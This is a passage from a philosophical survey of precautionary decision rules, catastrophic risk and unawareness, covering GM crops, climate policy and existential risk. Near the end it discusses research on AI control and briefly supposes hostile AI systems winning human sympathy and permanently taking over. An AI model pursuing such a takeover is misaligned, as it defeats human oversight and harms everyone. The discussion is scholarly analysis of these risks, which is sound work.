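*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a stricter rule for a smaller class of dangers. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of severely harming public health or the environment worldwide unless it is scientifically near-certain to be safe. Those who propose the action bear the burden of proof. The rule applies only if the harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover. A gambler who has lost all his money, for example, cannot keep playing to win it back.

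If −1,000 stands for ruin, their rule excludes approval however large the benefits, but it does not determine whether to choose the trial or rejection. For local harms, they recommend comparing costs and benefits in the ordinary way, provided the harm really would stay local.

One of their arguments is that small risks accumulate, as they do in Bostrom's urn of inventions. If each exposure carries one chance in ten thousand of ruin, the total chance grows like this:

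| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

That goes further than the table, in which a single exposure still adds only 0.01 per cent to the chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues reply that whatever makes one such risk look reasonable will make the next look reasonable too. This is a good reason to judge policies rather than isolated acts, but repeated exposure makes ruin certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000, however many exposures followed. The risk from a technology may shrink in a similar way as people learn to make it safer.

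In their other argument, they treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts for ever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can offset. Stefánsson mentions that the philosopher John Broome doubts the harm is infinite, since we are a finite species on a finite planet. If the loss is enormous but finite, a large benefit could justify a small enough chance of it.

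Infinite losses also make it harder to compare risky options. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and a one-in-two chance both have an infinite expected loss, although anyone would prefer the smaller chance. A government could compare the chances of ruin directly, but only if it knew which was greater. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty by treating some natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived natural variation for more than 3 billion years. This doesn't resolve choices between two human actions that both carry a real risk.

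The principle's restrictions therefore depend on which dangers count as ruinous. Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the plants can crossbreed with wild ones and because farmers grow single varieties over vast areas. They consider nuclear power a local risk when used in small quantities, and would apply their principle only to large-scale use. They do not apply it to vaccination. According to *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an essay on Read's website, the Philippine Supreme Court made the precautionary principle a decisive ground for acting against modified crops, and defenders of the ruling cited the work by Read and his co-authors.

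Taleb and colleagues believe that analysts can tell whether harm could spread globally without knowing what form it would take. But evidence that a gene can spread does not show that it would do serious damage, since a harmless gene could spread just as far. Their case against genetically modified crops needs another reason to think that the worst outcome is ruinous, and they rely mainly on how little anyone has tested for it.

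### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein's main objection to strong precautionary principles is that they lead to paralysis. Regulation has risks of its own, so a principle that forbids all possible risks forbids both regulating and not regulating. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) gives examples from the debate. Limits on modified crops or nuclear power might leave people short of food or energy, and a ban on pesticides in developing countries may help malaria spread.

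To add the objection to the example, suppose an epidemic might break out that only the new technology could stop. Rejection could then end at −1,000 as well, and so could the trial, if it took too long to get the technology ready. Peterson once proposed a rule that removes every option with any chance of an outcome below some fixed level. Here it would remove all three options, leaving the government with nothing to choose.

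Maximin cannot have this result, because at least one option always has the best worst outcome. But if all three options could end at −1,000, maximin would permit all of them. Gardiner's version would not apply, because no option would guarantee an acceptable minimum. These rules would then avoid contradiction but not help the government decide.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's objection rests on two assumptions. One is that any risk triggers the principle, whereas most actual versions mention serious harm. The other is that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal, which he thinks is unusual. Where they are unequal, Steel's demand for consistency offers an answer to the objection. If scientists know how the technology could cause a disaster, while the epidemic is only speculation, a rule that requires a known mechanism would count against approving the technology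 but not against rejecting it.

This works only if the evidence is stronger for one danger than for the other. If scientists understood both dangers equally well, no standard of evidence would separate them, and the government would have to lower its safety target or find another precaution, such as stockpiling the technology under guard and releasing it only in an epidemic. The objection then becomes the practical question of whether such a precaution exists.

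Some critics object that a cautious person could never cross the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian looks before crossing, and that an accident kills one person without causing others to make the same mistake. They also distrust precautions that add a new intervention, and prefer to remove the activity that creates the danger. When others warn of famine without genetically modified crops, they reply that hunger comes from bad policy and that the argument resembles urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Here they are disputing the need for the crops, which leaves open what a government should do if refusing a technology might itself lead to ruin.

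Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar concede that good decision-making does not always require caution, since heroes may rightly put possible gains before safety. They argue that the duty of precaution arises when people impose risks on others without consent, an idea they take from Petrenko and McArthur. Someone may play Russian roulette with his own life, but not with somebody else's, however small the chance of a death. They treat the principle as political, since societies want to avoid such risks while they pursue other goals. This explains why a regulator might be more cautious than an individual, but it does not resolve the epidemic case, because the people who would die for lack of the technology have not consented either.

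### Catastrophes that are merely imaginable

Sunstein's critique relies on the real risks of regulation, while the philosopher Neil Manson's needs only imaginable ones. Manson considers a principle that requires precaution whenever an activity might lead to catastrophe, however unlikely. With enough imagination, one can also think of a way for the precaution to end in catastrophe. God might severely punish people who form their beliefs to avoid future harms instead of following the evidence, or a ban on a harmless pesticide might lead to nuclear war through a long chain of accidents. The principle would therefore support every precaution and also its opposite.

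The usual reply is that a threat must be credible. This is Gardiner's fourth condition, and David Resnik includes it in his version of the principle, which calls for reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, precedent and analogy. He distinguishes it from probability, because we can find a threat plausible while thinking it almost certain not to happen. An asteroid impact is plausible in this sense because asteroids have hit the Earth before, whereas Manson's vengeful God has no comparable support.

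Steel's consistency requirement supports the same conclusion. If a merely conceivable catastrophe were enough to justify precaution, the rule would recommend against its own measures, so the government must require better evidence. Manson's objection therefore defeats rules with no standard of evidence, but it only slightly weakens the ones that Gardiner, Resnik and Steel defend. However, a real danger with no precedent and no accepted theory behind it would fail to meet the standard. The standard cannot be applied at all to dangers that nobody has yet conceived, so these need different rules.

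A related way to limit precaution is to ignore risks whose probability falls below some threshold, such as one in a million. Lawyers call these risks *de minimis*. Stefánsson reports that policymakers and courts commonly ignore them or treat them differently from other risks, which may save a good deal of time and money. He and Björn Lundgren object that small risks add up. Suppose a regulator with a one-in-a-million threshold approves 1,000 chemicals, each with an independent 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Together, the chemicals carry a risk of about one in 1,100. The regulator could assess them as a group, but it does not know how many more chemicals companies will submit later.

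The threshold is also hard to defend if there is no limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, as the economist Martin Weitzman assumes. Anyone who applies it needs at least a rough probability, which people lack for these dangers. A test of plausibility does not require one, but it is less precise and people will disagree more about the result.

### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 Peterson objected more generally that any precise precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable requirements on choice. Stewart (2024) sets out and extends this argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

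Under Peterson's first version of the principle, we should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and be indifferent between them if they are equally likely to do so. He combines this with covariance, the condition that, other things equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

To see the conflict, imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, in which each ticket is equally likely to be drawn.

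| | Tickets 1–90 | Tickets 91–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | Good outcome | Poor outcome | Catastrophe |
| Act B | Poor outcome | Good outcome | Catastrophe |

A and B each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the tie clause requires us to be indifferent between them. But A has a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome and B has only a 9 per cent chance. The acts are otherwise alike, so covariance requires us to prefer A, which is incompatible with being indifferent.

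In Stewart's proof, two acts have the same total chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to bring the worse of two catastrophes. The tie clause treats the acts as equal, even if the worse catastrophe would kill everybody and the other would kill a million people. A believer in precaution has little reason to accept this, and the simplest response is to drop the clause.

Peterson's second version of the precautionary principle says that we should prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal, but only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference between their probabilities is large enough. He considered this principle so weak that no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject it. But it conflicts with what he calls an Archimedean condition, which says that if a worse ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, people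 must accept that some non-negligible cut in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for the loss.

Suppose an excellent outcome is worth 100, a good one 10 and a catastrophe −1,000.

| | Excellent | Good | Catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act C | 9% | 90% | 1% | 8 |
| Act D | 90% | 8% | 2% | 70.8 |

If 1 per cent is not negligible and doubling it is a large enough difference, Peterson's second version requires choosing C. Someone willing to accept a higher chance of catastrophe for ordinary gains may prefer D, and a person who maximises expected utility certainly will. The disagreement is about whether any ordinary gain can justify a substantial increase in that chance. Peterson's theorem shows that people have to take a side, but it does not establish which side is right.

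### Replies, and Stewart's extension

Boyer-Kassem objected in 2017 that the Archimedean condition assumes what advocates of precaution deny. They may hold that fatal and non-fatal outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that no amount of ordinary benefit is comparable with a catastrophe. He also argued that Peterson's result covers only a small part of the principle's scope, because people mostly invoke precaution when they cannot define the outcomes well. Steel objected more narrowly that he saw no non-arbitrary way to say what change in the chance of catastrophe would "precisely" offset a change in the chance of something good.

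Peterson replied that he could probably extend the result to incomparable values. He suggested the rule that if two options are incomparable and we may choose one, we may also choose the other. Boyer-Kassem doubted that the extension was possible.

Stewart asks only which options are acceptable in a given choice, without assuming that people can rank all their options. In a choice between two, an option can be acceptable because it is better than the other, because the two are equal, or because people cannot compare them. Stewart also allows that people may be unable to say which of two events is more probable.

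Stewart also shows why Peterson's suggested rule is doubtful. Suppose someone has two reasonable rankings of three options. One puts X first, then Y, then Z, and the other reverses the order. X and Y are incomparable because the rankings disagree about them. It may be reasonable to choose X or Z, since each comes first in one ranking. But Y comes first in neither, so a person may reasonably exclude it even though X is acceptable.

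The conflict between covariance and the tie clause remains in this more general setting. The conflict over trade-offs also remains, under a much weaker condition than Peterson's. This condition requires only one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes and exactly one catastrophe among them, in which the option with a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. It answers Steel's objection because it does not require precise offsetting. It also does not assume that people can compare catastrophes with ordinary outcomes in general.

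A determined advocate of precaution can still deny that any such pair exists. Stewart considers this a drawback, because it rules out all trade-offs of this kind. The drawback may be smaller than it appears, because the theorem covers only non-negligible chances of catastrophe. Someone could therefore cross the road for a ten-dollar bill and still refuse to double a serious risk of extinction for any ordinary gain. But that person needs a line between negligible and serious risks, and so faces the difficulties with thresholds described above.

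### Trade-offs first or precaution first

Stewart suggests that the trouble comes from applying trade-offs and precaution at the same time, and considers a rule that applies them in turn. The decision-maker starts with the set of probabilities that the evidence permits. She keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Of these, she chooses the one whose lowest expected utility across the whole set of probabilities is highest. Decision theorists such as Isaac Levi had already studied this combination, which Stewart calls E + Γ.

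In the original example, with no epidemic, suppose the evidence puts the chance that the technology is dangerous between 0.1 and 5 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, approval is best, with an expected utility of about 9 compared with 6 for the trial. At 5 per cent, approval falls to −40.5 and the trial is best at 5.45. Rejection is never best in this range, so the government rules it out. It then chooses the remaining option with the higher minimum expected utility, which is the trial.

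The result depends heavily on the range of probabilities. If the evidence excludes no probability, each of the three options is best at some probability, and the government follows maximin and rejects the technology. If the range is only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, approval is best throughout, so it is the only option left after the first step. The government then accepts a chance of catastrophe that could be as high as 0.3 per cent, without giving precaution any separate weight.

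Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so their decision-maker avoids catastrophe first and then maximises expected utility. With a range of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, she would rule out approval and run the trial. Stewart expects strong supporters of precaution to prefer this order, and people attached to expected utility to prefer E + Γ. Others may dislike both, because it seems worth giving up some benefit for a very large gain in safety, and some safety for a very large benefit. Stewart knows of no precise and coherent rule that captures this middle view.

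When a decision-maker has a usable range of probabilities, E + Γ has the advantage of never selecting an option that is a worse choice under every permitted probability. But it can't be applied without that range, and Stefánsson doubts that experts' figures are more than guesses for some dangers, such as extinction caused by AI. The wider the range has to be, the more closely the rule resembles maximin, and the more it needs conditions like Gardiner's.

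### How much study is enough?

A government can delay its choice while it gathers more evidence. Stefánsson suggests that it might also pick an option that it can change later. Delay is itself a precaution with drawbacks, which Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, identifies as the direct cost of research, any dangers the research creates, and the benefits people lose while they wait.

Institutions ordinarily set a point at which to stop gathering evidence. A drug regulator requires certain kinds of trials and then decides, although another trial would always teach it something more. Munthe thinks this breaks down for existential risks. If humanity could end, it seems that reaching a decision can never matter more than making sure. Each such risk then resembles a black hole that could absorb all the time and money in the world. Steel's efficiency requirement does not help, because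 it minimises the cost of a given level of safety without setting that level.

The conclusion would not follow if people knew how much further research would reduce the expected loss. They could stop researching when another million dollars no longer reduced that loss by enough to be worth the money. This would happen eventually if the loss were finite and the easiest discoveries came first. Munthe's problem is most serious when nobody can estimate what further research would achieve.

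His theoretical answer relies on a "good enough" option. He imagines ten ways to handle a new farming biotechnology, from using it immediately to never using it, with more and more research in between. If one of the middle options is good enough, doing less research is irresponsible, because an adequate and safer course is available, and doing more becomes increasingly hard to justify. How much precaution is acceptable therefore depends on the alternatives. For example, doctors should be willing to wait longer for evidence about a new treatment if a decent one already exists than if patients have nothing.

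Munthe argues against defining "good enough" as a compromise between the extremes of the available options. If people already lived to 300 and a risky technology might extend their lives to 400 or 500, every option would be more than good enough. If the options were lifespans of 30, 40 and 50, none would be. Compromise also fails for an existential risk, because the possible loss is so great that only total commitment seems adequate. He therefore prefers an absolute standard. Humanity should not, for example, give up on clean water or on preventing antibiotic resistance for the sake of a distant escape to other stars. But he does not say what the standard is, and admits that nobody may be able to supply one.

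Munthe finds a pragmatic answer slightly more promising. People rarely begin an ambitious project without a concrete plan that includes an end, and once they start, they tend to find reasons to continue. An open-ended demand to study existential risks would therefore probably lead people either to do nothing or to spend too much on whatever they happened to start with. He recommends deciding in advance when to finish or give up. These limits can be somewhat arbitrary, since they only have to work reasonably well. For instance, a research programme might have a five-year budget and a list of findings that would justify renewing it.

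### The dispute over Pascal's wager

In a 2015 blog post, Munthe suggested that the case for attending to existential risks has the same form as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly inconvenience. He asked why people who worry about existential risks do not all go to mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström responded in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*.

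Häggström pointed out that religions make incompatible demands, so Pascal's wager does not support any particular one. Munthe answers that people can imagine just as many ways for humanity to end. The argument from existential risk would then support no particular action, or else justify devoting everything to the first danger that came to mind. The parallel is inexact because worshipping one god may offend another, whereas searching for asteroids does not normally make a pandemic more likely. The two projects compete for money, but people can divide it between them.

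Häggström also argued that existential risks have much better evidence behind them than religious doctrines about damnation. Munthe sees this as another arbitrary threshold, and finds it odd to dismiss a danger for being uncertain when the only reason to attend to such dangers is the size of the harm. Häggström's position is stronger in one respect, since a demand for evidence is not the same as a probability threshold. For example, craters are evidence of past asteroid impacts, whatever the chance of another. But Munthe also replies that to decide how much evidence a threat needs, people must already have some idea of how much effort it deserves, which is the question they were trying to answer.

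Häggström's last point was that he wants only a moderate amount of research, and he believed others like him do too. Munthe is not sure this is true, since Bostrom has called for existential risk to be a global priority. If it is, Munthe wants to know what justifies the moderation, given how much is at stake. Limits fixed in advance would allow roughly the modest programme Häggström describes, but Munthe supports them because he thinks people work badly without limits, not because he thinks the dangers warrant no more research.

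## Theory of choice when some outcomes have not been thought of

The precautionary rules described so far start from a list of possible outcomes, so they give no protection against outcomes nobody has listed. Philosophers and economists have tried to extend the theory of choice to people who know their lists are incomplete. They have found no way to calculate an unforeseen danger, but some of their results bear on which projects to attempt and how to carry them out.

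### Probability on an incomplete list

In probability theory, a person divides a total belief of 1 among a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is assumed to be true. When she learns something for certain, she strikes out the possibilities it excludes and scales up the others in proportion. She can never add a possibility to the list this way. If the true one was missing from the start, she has given all her belief to false ones.

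Steele and Stefánsson give an example in *Beyond Uncertainty* based on Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting the plants by hand.

| Option | The moth would eat the cactus | The moth would not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thriving, resources wasted |
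| Go on uprooting | Cactus thriving | Cactus thriving |

The table has no column in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest. The moth did eradicate the cactus in Australia, but some other imported pest controls turned out badly. The conservationist could calculate the expected utility of both options correctly and still leave out the main danger.

Steele and Stefánsson count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming in this sense because they lacked the concept. Someone who knows about a danger but does not think of it at the time is also unaware of it. A checklist can help only in the second case, because people cannot list a danger that nobody has conceived of.

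A list of possibilities can grow by expansion or by refinement. Suppose someone is deciding whether to rent or buy a flat. If she realises that the landlord could sell it, she expands her list by adding a possibility incompatible with those she had considered. If she realises that interest rates could rise, she refines the list by splitting each old possibility in two, according to whether they do.

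### The catch-all

The obvious way to complete a list of possible outcomes is to add "something else", which makes the list complete by definition. Any newly described danger then refines the list, because it was already part of "something else". The philosopher Chloé de Canson has argued that a rational person would always give this catch-all some probability.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a fully general catch-all makes sense. To understand "everything I have left out", a person would need some grasp of all possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones she has thought of. But she cannot describe some of them, and the idea of a set of all possibilities may not even be coherent. Since sensible people often hold beliefs about vaguely described things, Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest entry, the subjective catch-all, which stands for whatever a person thinks she may have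 left out.

Even the modest version is hard to use, because people normally revise a probability by asking how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Suppose a new technology passes a year of tests. How much this should reduce the fear of an unforeseen danger depends on how likely such a danger would be to appear within a year, and nobody can estimate that for a danger they cannot describe. Some people do assign a probability to the catch-all for existential risk, but they need another basis for it, such as a record of past surprises.

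The value of the catch-all is just as difficult to set. Suppose that, on a government's list, approving a technology has an expected utility of 4.9 and rejecting it has 0. The government then adds a catch-all with a probability of 1 per cent. Approval is still better unless the unforeseen outcomes are on average worse than about −485. If the catch-all has a probability of 10 per cent, the threshold is about −44. A government with no idea what value to assign to the catch-all cannot tell whether approval is better.

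This calculation also assumes that rejection has no unforeseen outcomes. If it does have some, the government has to compare the unforeseen outcomes of the two options, which would cancel out if they were equally likely and equally bad.

### Keeping old beliefs in proportion

Experiments can show how people judge an incomplete list, but not how they ought to change their minds when it grows. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that both had some probability beforehand, the ratio between them should stay the same:

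P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Here P is the person's probability before she becomes aware of the new possibility, and P₊ is her probability afterwards.

Suppose doctors think there is an 80 per cent chance that a virus caused an outbreak and a 20 per cent chance that a bacterium did. A colleague then suggests a poison, which nobody had considered, and they give it a 10 per cent chance. Reverse Bayesianism requires the virus to remain four times as likely as the bacterium, so their probabilities fall to 72 and 18 per cent, but it does not determine the 10 per cent given to the poison. Keeping the ratio fixed seems right, since thinking of a poison gives no reason to favour either the virus or the bacterium over the other.

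The rule fails when the new possibility bears on the old ones. Suppose the doctors at first thought the virus and the bacterium equally likely, and came to favour the virus only because antibiotics failed. The antibiotics were certain to fail if the cause was a virus and 25 per cent likely to fail if it was a bacterium, which gives the ratio of four to one. A pharmacist then points out that the antibiotics may have been counterfeit. The doctors had not thought of this, and consider it as likely as not.

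Counterfeit drugs would have failed whatever caused the illness. The chance of failure given a bacterium was therefore 62.5 per cent, and the virus is now only 1.6 times as likely as the bacterium, or about 62 per cent against 38. It was reasonable for the doctors to change the ratio after thinking of a new possibility, even though they had not tested the drugs or seen another patient.

Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples of this kind. In one, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house and suspects an affair, until somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. In another, physicists learn of a new idea, Einstein's special theory of relativity, and it changes their relative confidence in older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

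A defender of the rule could say that the doctors first added the possibility of counterfeit drugs without changing the ratio, and then revised the ratio by ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. This defence also makes the rule much less useful, since almost any final ratio is compatible with the rule if a second step is allowed.

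A weaker rule would keep the old probabilities fixed conditional on one of the old possibilities being true. The philosopher Anna Mahtani's coin example counts against this rule too. Someone about to see a coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads and the lion 50 per cent each. She then realises that some coins of this kind have Stonehenge on that side instead. Heads should stay at 50 per cent, while the lion might fall to 40 and Stonehenge get 10. Given that the coin shows heads or a lion, the lion now has a probability of 40/90, or about 44 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent the rule requires.

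Steele and Stefánsson see little prospect of a general rule for revising probabilities when a new possibility is thought of. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay fixed if the new one is irrelevant to the comparison, but people have to judge that case by case. A newly described danger may therefore change the estimates of older ones on a list of catastrophes. The idea of nuclear winter gave people a new reason to think that nuclear war could end civilisation, but no new reason to fear a pandemic. Anyone who had scaled down all their earlier estimates in proportion would have missed this difference.

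### Planning for surprises

A person can sometimes foresee that she will make a discovery of a certain broad kind, and Steele and Stefánsson think this is enough for planning. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Even its proponents admit that scientists cannot yet predict the consequences of using it worldwide. Officials can add "a serious side effect we cannot yet describe" to their list of possible side effects and reason about it much as they reason about the others.

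The possibility of discovering an effect they have not thought of can affect what officials should believe now. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the technique is safe, but see a 30 per cent chance that research will reveal an unexpected effect that would reduce their confidence to 50 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because even if the officials became certain of safety in the other 70 per cent of cases, their later confidence would average only 85 per cent. They should already be less than 90 per cent confident, although they have no idea what the effect might be. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle of this kind, which they call Awareness Reflection.

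Such planning only works for surprises that fit a category people already have. It also requires a figure like the 30 per cent, which would most naturally come from experience. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) examine what experience can support. They show that in the standard formal models, a person cannot even believe that she is unaware of something. In those models, believing a claim means that it is true in every possibility she considers, and none of these contains the thing she has missed.

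Grant and Quiggin therefore turn to induction. Everyone has discovered possibilities they had overlooked, so they can expect to discover more. People can also see that others have overlooked things, and have no reason to think they are an exception.

Experience often supports the claim that one has missed something and seldom counts against it, because people often find that an old list of possible outcomes was incomplete but can hardly ever establish that one was complete. Taken alone, this argument would justify expecting surprises almost everywhere. Grant and Quiggin also allow people to judge from experience that they understand some actions well, which is more useful because it separates routine projects from novel ones.

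Past surprises are a weaker guide to how likely the next one is or how much harm it will do. Induction from them does not produce a probability, so it cannot supply the officials' 30 per cent. The record also cannot include a surprise that caused human extinction, because humanity has survived every surprise so far.

### Precaution as a rule of thumb

*Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) uses this kind of induction to justify precaution. In its model, a decision-maker can pay for a study before approving or rejecting a project. The following numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions.

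The project brings a benefit of 10. The government knows the project also has a 10 per cent chance of doing 20 units of damage, so approval seems to be worth 8. But some projects of this kind contain a severe hazard that the government has not thought of. In those projects, any damage would be 1,000 instead of 20, so approval is worth −90. A study costs 1 and always reveals the severe hazard if it is there.

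A government that trusts its own list approves the project. It sees no point in a study, because it expects to approve the project whatever the study finds. A more sophisticated government still cannot describe the severe hazard, but it remembers that similar projects have gone wrong in ways nobody foresaw. Grant and Quiggin offer it two rules:

- **Strict rule:** if there is an option that is safe from surprises, exclude every plan that is exposed to unfavourable ones.
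- **Weaker rule:** exclude such a plan unless the government can add a fallback that limits the loss to less than the plan is expected to gain if there is no surprise.

A government that follows the strict rule rejects the project. It also refuses to pay for the study, because the study might lead to rejection, leaving the government 1 unit worse off than if it had done nothing. Grant and Quiggin find it somewhat perverse for a principle of caution to rule out learning more. Under the weaker rule, the government pays for the study, approves the project if the study finds no severe hazard, and otherwise rejects it.

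The table shows how well each policy would do on average, as calculated by an outsider who knows about the severe hazard.

| Chance that the project contains the severe hazard | Approve without a study | Strict rule | Weaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 20% | −11.6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 90% | −80.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Grant and Quiggin prove that the strict rule does better than approval without study whenever such approval would lose on average. In this example, that happens when the chance of the hazard is above about 8 per cent. They also prove that the weaker rule beats the strict one if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. When little is lost by taking the fallback, the weaker rule can still be better at higher probabilities. Here it is better until the chance of the hazard reaches 87.5 per cent.

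The government cannot tell which row of the table it is in. If it considers just the outcomes it has thought of, either form of precaution can only make the expected result worse. Grant and Quiggin therefore treat precaution as a rule of thumb that people should apply before they calculate expected utility, and compare it to advice from a better-informed outsider. They call such a rule "ecologically rational" if it leads to better results than the naive calculation in the circumstances where people use it.

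The case for the rule depends on whether surprises in the field are mostly bad. If they are, an analysis limited to known risks will make novel projects look better than they are, and precaution corrects the bias. Surprises may be mostly bad in environmental projects, but probably not in basic research, where unexpected findings are much of the reason for doing the work. A government that applied the strict rule to basic research would prevent good surprises as well as bad ones.

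Grant and Quiggin also consider a company that receives the benefit of a project while the public bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the company has no reason to pay for a study, which could only lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects every unstudied project, the company gets nothing unless it commissions a study, in which case it can expect 7 when the chance of the severe hazard is 20 per cent. This supports placing the burden of proof on the proponent, as the Wingspread text does.

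The argument assumes that the regulator sees the true result and accepts a favourable study as sufficient. But a company that controls the study may hide a bad result. If the regulator demands proof that no unknown hazard exists, the company will not pay for a study, because no study can provide that proof.

### Pilot projects and the status quo

A fallback can be a pilot project rather than a study on paper. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle*, suggests that a pilot may reveal hazards without exposing people to the large losses that a full project might cause.

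This works only if the harm would stay small and become visible before the pilot ends. Releasing the Australian moth on a single farm would not have confined any harm to that farm, because moths breed and fly away. A slow harm could also go unnoticed during the pilot. In the example above, suppose the chance of the severe hazard is 20 per cent and the pilot detects it only half the time. The expected result of the weaker rule then falls from 5.4 to −3.6, which is worse than rejecting the project.

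Both rules also need an option that is safe from surprises. Grant and Quiggin accept that without one, precaution might exclude every choice, as its critics say. Quiggin shows how hard it can be to identify the safe option in climate policy. Carrying on as usual means rising emissions and an increasingly unfamiliar climate, even though it sounds like the status quo. He argues that the choice should depend on which option is free of surprises, and he chooses stabilising the climate. He puts the cost of cutting emissions by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2050 at about 3 per cent of national income, and thinks this estimate is unlikely to be far wrong. The climate's response to continued emissions is much less predictable.

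Quiggin recommends a greenhouse gas target low enough to leave a fallback. If concentrations stabilised at 450 parts per million and the climate then reacted worse than expected, he thinks emergency measures might lower the effective concentration by up to 100 parts per million. These measures include a crash programme to end fossil fuel use, large-scale tree planting and injecting aerosols into the stratosphere. But Quiggin acknowledges that injecting aerosols, a form of solar radiation management, may have unforeseen effects of its own. That risk weakens his argument, because a fallback that could itself cause harm does not reliably limit the loss.

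### Should altruists suspend judgement?

An impartial altruist wants to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the impartial good alone gives such a person no reason to choose one strategy over another.

DiGiovanni represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The set contains every precise way of weighing the possibilities, including the catch-all, that the evidence does not rule out. Strategy A is better than strategy B only if:

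EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for every distribution p in the set

EVₚ is the expected value of a strategy under distribution p. If strategy A has the higher expected value under some distributions and strategy B under others, the two strategies are incomparable. He rejects averaging over the set of distributions, because any choice of weights would bring back the arbitrary precision the set was meant to avoid.

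He thinks the set must be very wide when unforeseen outcomes matter. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that the campaign might make it easier for hostile AI systems to win human sympathy and take over. Perhaps she should now expect other unforeseen drawbacks. To work out how many, she would need to know what leads her to think of some possibilities and miss others. She may have missed drawbacks of her campaign because she likes to act, or missed benefits because she is too cautious.

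Dividing the future into broad categories does not solve the problem, because each category covers very different worlds. For example, DiGiovanni finds it unclear whether humans colonising space would be better than AI systems with their own aims doing so.

DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, research into preventing AI systems from causing harm even if their aims are bad. He supposes that this research could change the probability of a permanent AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. It might raise the probability by making AI companies complacent or by helping them build more powerful systems. If each percentage point of reduction were worth 1 unit and nothing else mattered, the research would be worth between −1 and +2 units, so it would be incomparable with doing nothing. DiGiovanni says he made up these figures, but argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower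 range.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill had already denied that the range is so wide. In a 2021 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of beliefs would include one that puts the expected number of lives saved by spending $100 on reducing AI risk as low as 0.001. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how such efforts could backfire.

Someone might defend Greaves and MacAskill by saying that people choose AI control because they know of a way it could reduce the danger, whereas its unforeseen effects might go either way. If there is no reason to expect these effects to be bad on balance, it seems sensible to assume they cancel out and act on the known benefit. DiGiovanni rightly replies that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that it averages zero. But a range that includes a net loss also needs support. His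 examples of how the work could backfire show that a loss is possible, not that it deserves as much weight as his range allows.

His standard for comparison is also very strict, because a single permitted distribution can prevent one strategy from counting as better than another. The rule E + Γ, which Stewart examined, can select one of two strategies even if neither is better under every permitted distribution, but the selection is a guess if the limits of the set of distributions are guesses.

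DiGiovanni accepts that people with local goals can estimate the effects of their actions well enough. A government that wants to prevent mass deaths over the next twenty years faces far fewer unforeseen consequences, because it does not have to compare human and machine civilisations across the universe. And if two strategies really are incomparable, there is no more reason to do nothing than to act. His argument therefore does not support precaution, or count against it, for people with local goals.

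### Acting on an incomplete list

The simplest practical response is to prefer plans that people can change. Economists usually explain the value of waiting by what a decision-maker might learn, which requires them to list the possibilities. Grant and Quiggin's fallback requires no such list, because a government can stop a project for a reason it had not imagined when the project began.

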